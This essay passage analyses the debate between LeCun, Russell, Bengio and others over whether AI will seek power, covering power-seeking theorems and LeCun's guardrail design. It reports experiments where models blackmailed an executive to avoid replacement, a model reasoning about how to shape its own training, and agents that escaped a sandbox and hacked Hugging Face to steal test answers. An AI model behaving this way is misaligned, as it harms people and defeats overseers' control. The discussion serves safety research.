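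Russell, Zador and LeCun assume different values of *q* and *c*. Russell set both to zero, so any threat makes interference the best plan. Zador objects that *q* is large, because people fight back. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the robot has no reason to interfere even without a penalty. But this protection weakens as machines become more capable, because they are less likely to fail. LeCun's guardrail makes *c* large. In the example, any penalty above 0.02 would be enough, so he is right that an instrumental goal can be a weak motive. But it can also be a strong one if the threat is likely or the task is valuable. If the human were certain to switch the robot off, staying on would be worth as much to it as the coffee. And if the task were worth 100 instead of 1, the penalty of 0.5 would no longer stop the robot, because disabling the human would be worth 99.5 and leaving the human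 alone only 98.

A guardrail also has to satisfy the condition for every action that would keep the robot running, including actions nobody has thought of. Richard Mallah made this objection in the Facebook thread, writing that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective.

### How many goals make power useful

The coffee robot example shows that a machine without a drive to dominate can have a reason to overpower someone, but not how common such machines would be. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question, and cites LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that the worry comes from treating machines like people.

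"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures the power of a state by averaging, over many possible reward functions, the best result an agent starting there could get. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so it gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power, whatever its goal.

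They then asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To find out, they shuffle a reward function so that the same rewards belong to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Staying alive is optimal in four of the six possible orders, because death is worth the most in only two. If there were a hundred outcomes that required staying alive, death would be the best outcome in only one of every 101 orders.

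Turner and colleagues proved a general version for Markov decision processes. Under certain conditions, if the futures that one action leaves open include a copy of the futures that another leaves open, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions. Shutdown usually leaves only one future open. So for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal for more of these reward functions than accepting it is.

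Turner and colleagues acknowledge several of these theorems' limits. The theorems apply to optimal policies in fully visible worlds with a finite number of states, while real systems often observe only part of their surroundings and rarely learn optimal policies. They also treat the shuffled reward functions as equally important, while designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an agent that seeks power in this sense would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

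Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. They showed that the same tendency appears in any "retargetable" decision-making process, roughly one that people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its settings. They suspect that useful general-purpose AI will be retargetable, since people want to give it many different tasks. But they warn that training a system with a reward does not necessarily make it pursue that reward. A theorem about what a reward function favours is therefore not enough to predict what a trained machine will do.

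Turner later reviewed the 2019 debate and called it very confused. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it, given their beliefs about the world and the objectives people will choose. He also found a logical error in the summary under the headline of LeCun and Zador's article. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but it does not follow that something that did not evolve will have no reason to survive. Still, he credited them with one good question: since people choose the objective, why must it be one that rewards seeking power?

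### Recent disputes about instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the fear of a takeover, and it is much harder to establish. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

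Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorems most reward functions would favour going there. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is shutdown under another name, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad adds that he himself could help an old lady cross the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he gives these four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but his preference for helping is not a matter of luck.

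These are strong objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but they are much weaker against Russell's example, which involves one stated goal and no counting. The man who won't rob a bank is held back by his other values, so a machine would need similar values to be safe in the same way.

Thorstad thinks machines may well have them. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that an AI system won't take every instruction literally, but what a chatbot says it would do is weaker evidence than what an agent does when it has a task and the means to carry it out.

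Some of Thorstad's examples also cast doubt on LeCun's third premise, that machines will lack dangerous motives unless somebody deliberately adds them. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also picked up the goal of collecting keys, which nobody had intended. When there were plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material, and that no known case comes close to a wish to disempower humanity. He may be right, but his reply is about how well training works, while LeCun's premise was that people choose a machine's motives.

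Tarsney comes closer to vindicating instrumental convergence. He considers agents with randomly generated goals and counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves, for several precise versions of this definition, that such agents are more likely to choose the more powerful position. But often neither position is more powerful than the other. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to secure a few successes. We can't say which position an agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent it is.

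Tarsney finds one situation in which the thesis is more informative. If an agent has a good chance of gaining almost total control, it will be tempted to try for nearly any goal, unless it can already expect to do very well without that control or the attempt would require giving up too much. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, the thesis may not be very informative. He also notes that gaining power need not mean taking it from others, though it tends to when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

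The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. He argues that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards some choices, such as keeping options open, and he finds no bias towards self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that an agent has an incentive to avoid human override whatever its goals are, but concedes that behaviour cannot be predicted from an incentive of unknown size. The coffee robot, for example, has an incentive to stop the human for any positive *p*, but when *p* is 0.02, a small penalty outweighs it.

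Thorstad and Gallow give good reasons to doubt that most capable machines would try to take over. But LeCun's second premise still fails, because a machine can have a reason to seize control without a built-in drive to dominate. His third premise would not make machines safe even if it were true, since the coffee robot is dangerous without anyone having given it such a drive. To show that a takeover is unlikely, LeCun has to rely on his fourth premise, that designers will add guardrails, and on their having enough time to correct the ones that fail.

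He came close to accepting this by the end of the Facebook thread, where he listed what he thought he and Russell might agree on. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought their remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a machine that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that nobody can change. Instrumental convergence is relevant to that risk too, because a machine whose objective is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if people change that objective, so it has a reason to prevent the corrections LeCun is counting on.

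## Whether safeguards will hold, and what AI agents have done so far

LeCun has a specific plan for the guardrails that his fourth premise relies on. He sketched it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which he called a position paper rather than a technical one. He now usually calls the approach "objective-driven" AI.

### How the design works

An LLM produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, without first comparing the results of different answers. LeCun wants a machine that predicts what its actions would lead to and compares the outcomes before it does anything. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, which work roughly as follows:

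1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun describes as the machine's "discomfort". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed in advance and never learns. The other part, the critic, learns from experience to predict the intrinsic cost of later states.
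5. The actor changes the sequence until it finds the one with the lowest total cost. The machine takes the first action, looks at the world again and repeats the process.

The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others to suit the task.

Guardrails go into the intrinsic cost. Suppose a household robot is carrying boiling soup to a table. Each second adds 1 to the cost, and a guardrail adds 100 if hot liquid comes within a metre of a person. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes within a metre of a toddler, so its total is 110. A detour takes 15 seconds and has a total of 15, so the robot takes it, even if nobody trained it in that kitchen. LeCun told Time that a system like this, "by construction, cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails".

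That guarantee depends on how well the machine predicts outcomes and scores them. If the world model does not predict that the toddler will run across the room, or the cost module does not identify a child under a blanket, the direct route is assigned a cost of 10 and the robot takes it. Making the guardrail an absolute rule instead of a penalty would not help, because the robot would not detect that it was breaking the rule.

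The intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 paper contains more than guardrails. His examples include pain, fear, curiosity, pleasure in human company, and a form of hunger that depends on how much power the robot has left. In 2015 he told the BBC that he saw no reason to build robots with a need for food or an instinct for self-preservation. The hunger in his 2022 design is a built-in drive, although it is very different from a wish to rule.

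LeCun also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the machine's behaviour drift. This makes the machine safer in one respect, because it cannot edit its own objective. But at the end of the 2019 Facebook debate, LeCun argued that people must be able to update an objective whenever bad effects appear. Presumably engineers would do this by building a new machine with a corrected cost, which works only if they can switch off the old one.

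### Whether anyone can write the costs

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, accepts in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that this design might lead to controllable and kind machines. But he objects that nobody yet knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity each give a machine a reason to want control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery, and realises that people may not want to recharge it, has a reason to charm them into doing so or to find a way to recharge without their permission. He doesn't think removing these drives would solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives.

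LeCun's design also includes drives meant to make the machine care about people. The paper describes them in a few phrases, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagines people watching video from the robot and rating whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising it. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it and put it into the intrinsic cost. A machine could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, because they would be delirious and keep thanking it. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind, though not necessarily this one, would be pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

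The example reflects a general weakness of neural networks, which are often unreliable in situations unlike those they trained on. In LeCun's design, the frozen network has to score situations that no human ever rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. Meanwhile, the actor searches for the plan with the lowest estimated cost. If a mistake gives some terrible plan a low cost estimate, a thorough search is likely to find that plan, and the machine can't tell it from a brilliant one. A more capable machine can consider more plans, so it has more chances to find such mistakes.

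Byrnes is criticising his own reconstruction, and LeCun may have had something better in mind. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the design that might answer his objections. Byrnes also agrees that a solution probably exists in principle, since human brains have drives that make most people kind at least some of the time. But LeCun's approach still needs research before it can serve as a safeguard. In 2023 he told The Hub that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Moments later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

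### The comparison with turbojets

LeCun usually answers doubts about AI safety by comparing AI to turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. He told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem", though a difficult one. He is partly right, because many safety problems depend on the details of a design. Byrnes could make his objections specific only because LeCun had published a design.

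The history of aviation is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. Time's editors added a note to his interview saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and investigators could examine the wreckage. The comparison therefore supports LeCun if AI failures are small and visible at first, as his fifth premise predicts, but it offers little evidence about a first failure that is too large to recover from. An AI system with an objective might also have a reason to hide a fault from inspectors, which a jet engine does not.

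Byrnes objects to treating safety as one engineering detail among many. He asks readers to imagine a proposal to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on whether the species will care about humans. He thinks researchers should stop all other work on such a project until they have answered that question.

### Whether AI should have goals at all

Bengio would prefer not to write goals for a powerful machine. In *AI Scientists*, he models a system on an idealised scientist. It would build theories to explain what it observes, stay uncertain between theories that fit the data equally well, and answer questions without trying to change the world. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals.

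Bengio repeated the proposal at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi the following month. In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun replied that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that his recommendation was "the exact opposite" of Bengio's. LeCun wants AI systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails they cannot break.

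LeCun is right that even a system that only makes predictions has an objective in training, such as minimising its errors. But predicting the world accurately is a different objective from changing it, and Bengio is mainly worried about the second kind. The weakness of his proposal is that people also want AI to do things for them. He suggests that the same approach might provide numerical safety guarantees for a system that has to act. That would bring it closer to LeCun's design, since both would predict the consequences of an action before taking it. The choice between them depends largely on Byrnes's question of whether anyone can write a safe set of costs, because if nobody can, it is a bad idea to build a machine that can only minimise them.

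In the same post, LeCun agreed with Bengio that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", because in his view they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. That describes the first stage of their training well, but companies then train them further by trial and error. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes how this later training rewards models for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools and pleasing human raters. He argues that the resulting models behave as though they were pursuing whatever the training rewarded. If so, current agents already have something like the goals LeCun recommends, but without his hard-wired guardrails.

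### LeCun on the systems that exist

LeCun had already called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" in his 2023 interview with The Hub, where he bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems. The bet runs until June 2028, but it looks poor in late 2026, because LLMs still underlie the leading chatbots and agents. He could claim some credit for predicting that they would need to reason and plan. In his piece with Manyika, he told readers that systems which generate many candidate answers and choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs".

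In Seoul in October 2026 he sounded less worried. 박 reported him saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them further on selected examples) so that they don't give dangerous answers. This need not contradict his earlier view, since a chatbot that refuses a dangerous question may still be unsafe as an agent. But he had told Manyika that fine-tuning covers the common questions and always leaves a "long tail" of others, on which the system may produce nonsense. He was talking about wrong answers rather than dangerous ones, but people could use the same gap to get around a safeguard. Nam quotes him saying at the Seoul event that any system acting in the real or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it will act safely. He thinks LLMs are bad at this, so by his own standard LLM agents are not safe.

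His statements about what AI can do have become outdated faster. In 2019 he said that no AI system was autonomous. In June 2023 he told The Hub that it was hard enough to get the best system to run for an hour without crashing. That October he told the Financial Times that debating existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Agents now work on software tasks for long periods without a person directing each step.

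LeCun has partly allowed for this. In Seoul he said that present AI mostly reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. According to Nam, he explained that code and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. He also told Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and improve. He pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere.

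These limits are real, but the exception is large. An agent doesn't need a cat's understanding of the physical world to break into a computer network. AI research is also largely mathematics and software, so I. J. Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion depends on ability in those two areas. LeCun expects progress to be gradual because it has to happen in many fields. But if AI speeds up AI research first, progress in the other fields could speed up too, and people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

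### Experiments on AI agents

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiments on whether agents will harm people to protect themselves. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at a fictional firm. In one scenario, they instructed the model to pursue a business goal. The model then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

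Models almost never blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. This suggests blackmail was a means to another goal, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Instructions not to harm people or exploit their personal affairs reduced blackmail but did not stop it. LeCun could fairly reply that a sentence in an LLM's instructions is not the kind of guardrail he has in mind.

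The main criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. Lynch and colleagues put the threat and the means of blackmail close together in the emails, and blocked most harmless ways to achieve the goal. They acknowledged this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. So the models did not resort to blackmail simply because they recognised a test, though a model's stated conclusion may not reliably show why it acted.

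Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into the animals. This is a more careful version of LeCun's charge that people project human traits onto AI. It gives good reason not to conclude that a model wanted to survive, but a blackmail email does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it had any desires.

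In October 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a finding that did not depend on a staged threat. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* describes a Chinese model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. That is mild compared with blackmail, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding matters for LeCun's fifth premise because developers correct a model largely by training it, and a model that behaves differently to influence its training makes correction less reliable.

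### Whether models learn from science fiction

Stories about AI could also affect how AI behaves. LLMs learn from human writing, including stories in which a computer fights to avoid being switched off, and a model in a similar situation might do the same. In his September 2026 post, Bengio offers a related hypothesis, that imitation may reinforce the instrumental goal of self-preservation because it is such a common theme in human writing.

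Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training fairly small language models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour more common, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training of the kind companies use to make chatbots helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them. The results may not carry over to much larger models, and they concern writing about AI in general, including researchers' warnings as well as films.

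If the effect is real, it partly supports LeCun. Some alarming behaviour would come from imitating people, as he says, and developers could reduce it by changing the training text. But it also counts against his third premise, that machines will lack dangerous motives unless somebody deliberately adds them, because models would have learned self-preservation from science fiction without any designer choosing to teach it.

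### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

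LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes made by companies that, he said, often don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

Bengio drew the opposite conclusion. In a Korea Times interview, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said there was a reason that companies were saying "this is going too fast, that we're losing control", and that people like him had long expected this. In his own post he argued that such behaviour could become more severe as agents grow more capable, unless developers change how they train them, though he does not regard that outcome as inevitable.

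The incident fits LeCun's argument because the agents showed no sign of wanting to rule. They were working on a test people had given them. OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrail features for the test, so the incident does not show that guardrails fail when developers use them. People also found out quickly. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

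For Bengio, the same facts show why an AI can be dangerous without wanting to rule. The agents had an ordinary goal, and breaking into another company's computers helped them achieve it, much as Russell's coffee robot finds a reason to disable a human. If LeCun is right that the agents did exactly what people had asked, then doing what people ask is not enough to make an agent safe. The sandbox also failed, and in 2023 LeCun had counted on sandboxes as a way to develop AI safely. He had also said that companies would have no incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them. But that incentive may not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test.

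LeCun's explanation is probably correct, since a better sandbox might well have contained the agents, but it creates a problem for his fourth premise. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that instrumental convergence would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". OpenAI's agents were not superintelligent, and their objective was not moronic. Even so, by LeCun's own account, some of the most capable AI developers in the world had built a powerful system and failed to contain it because of bad design.
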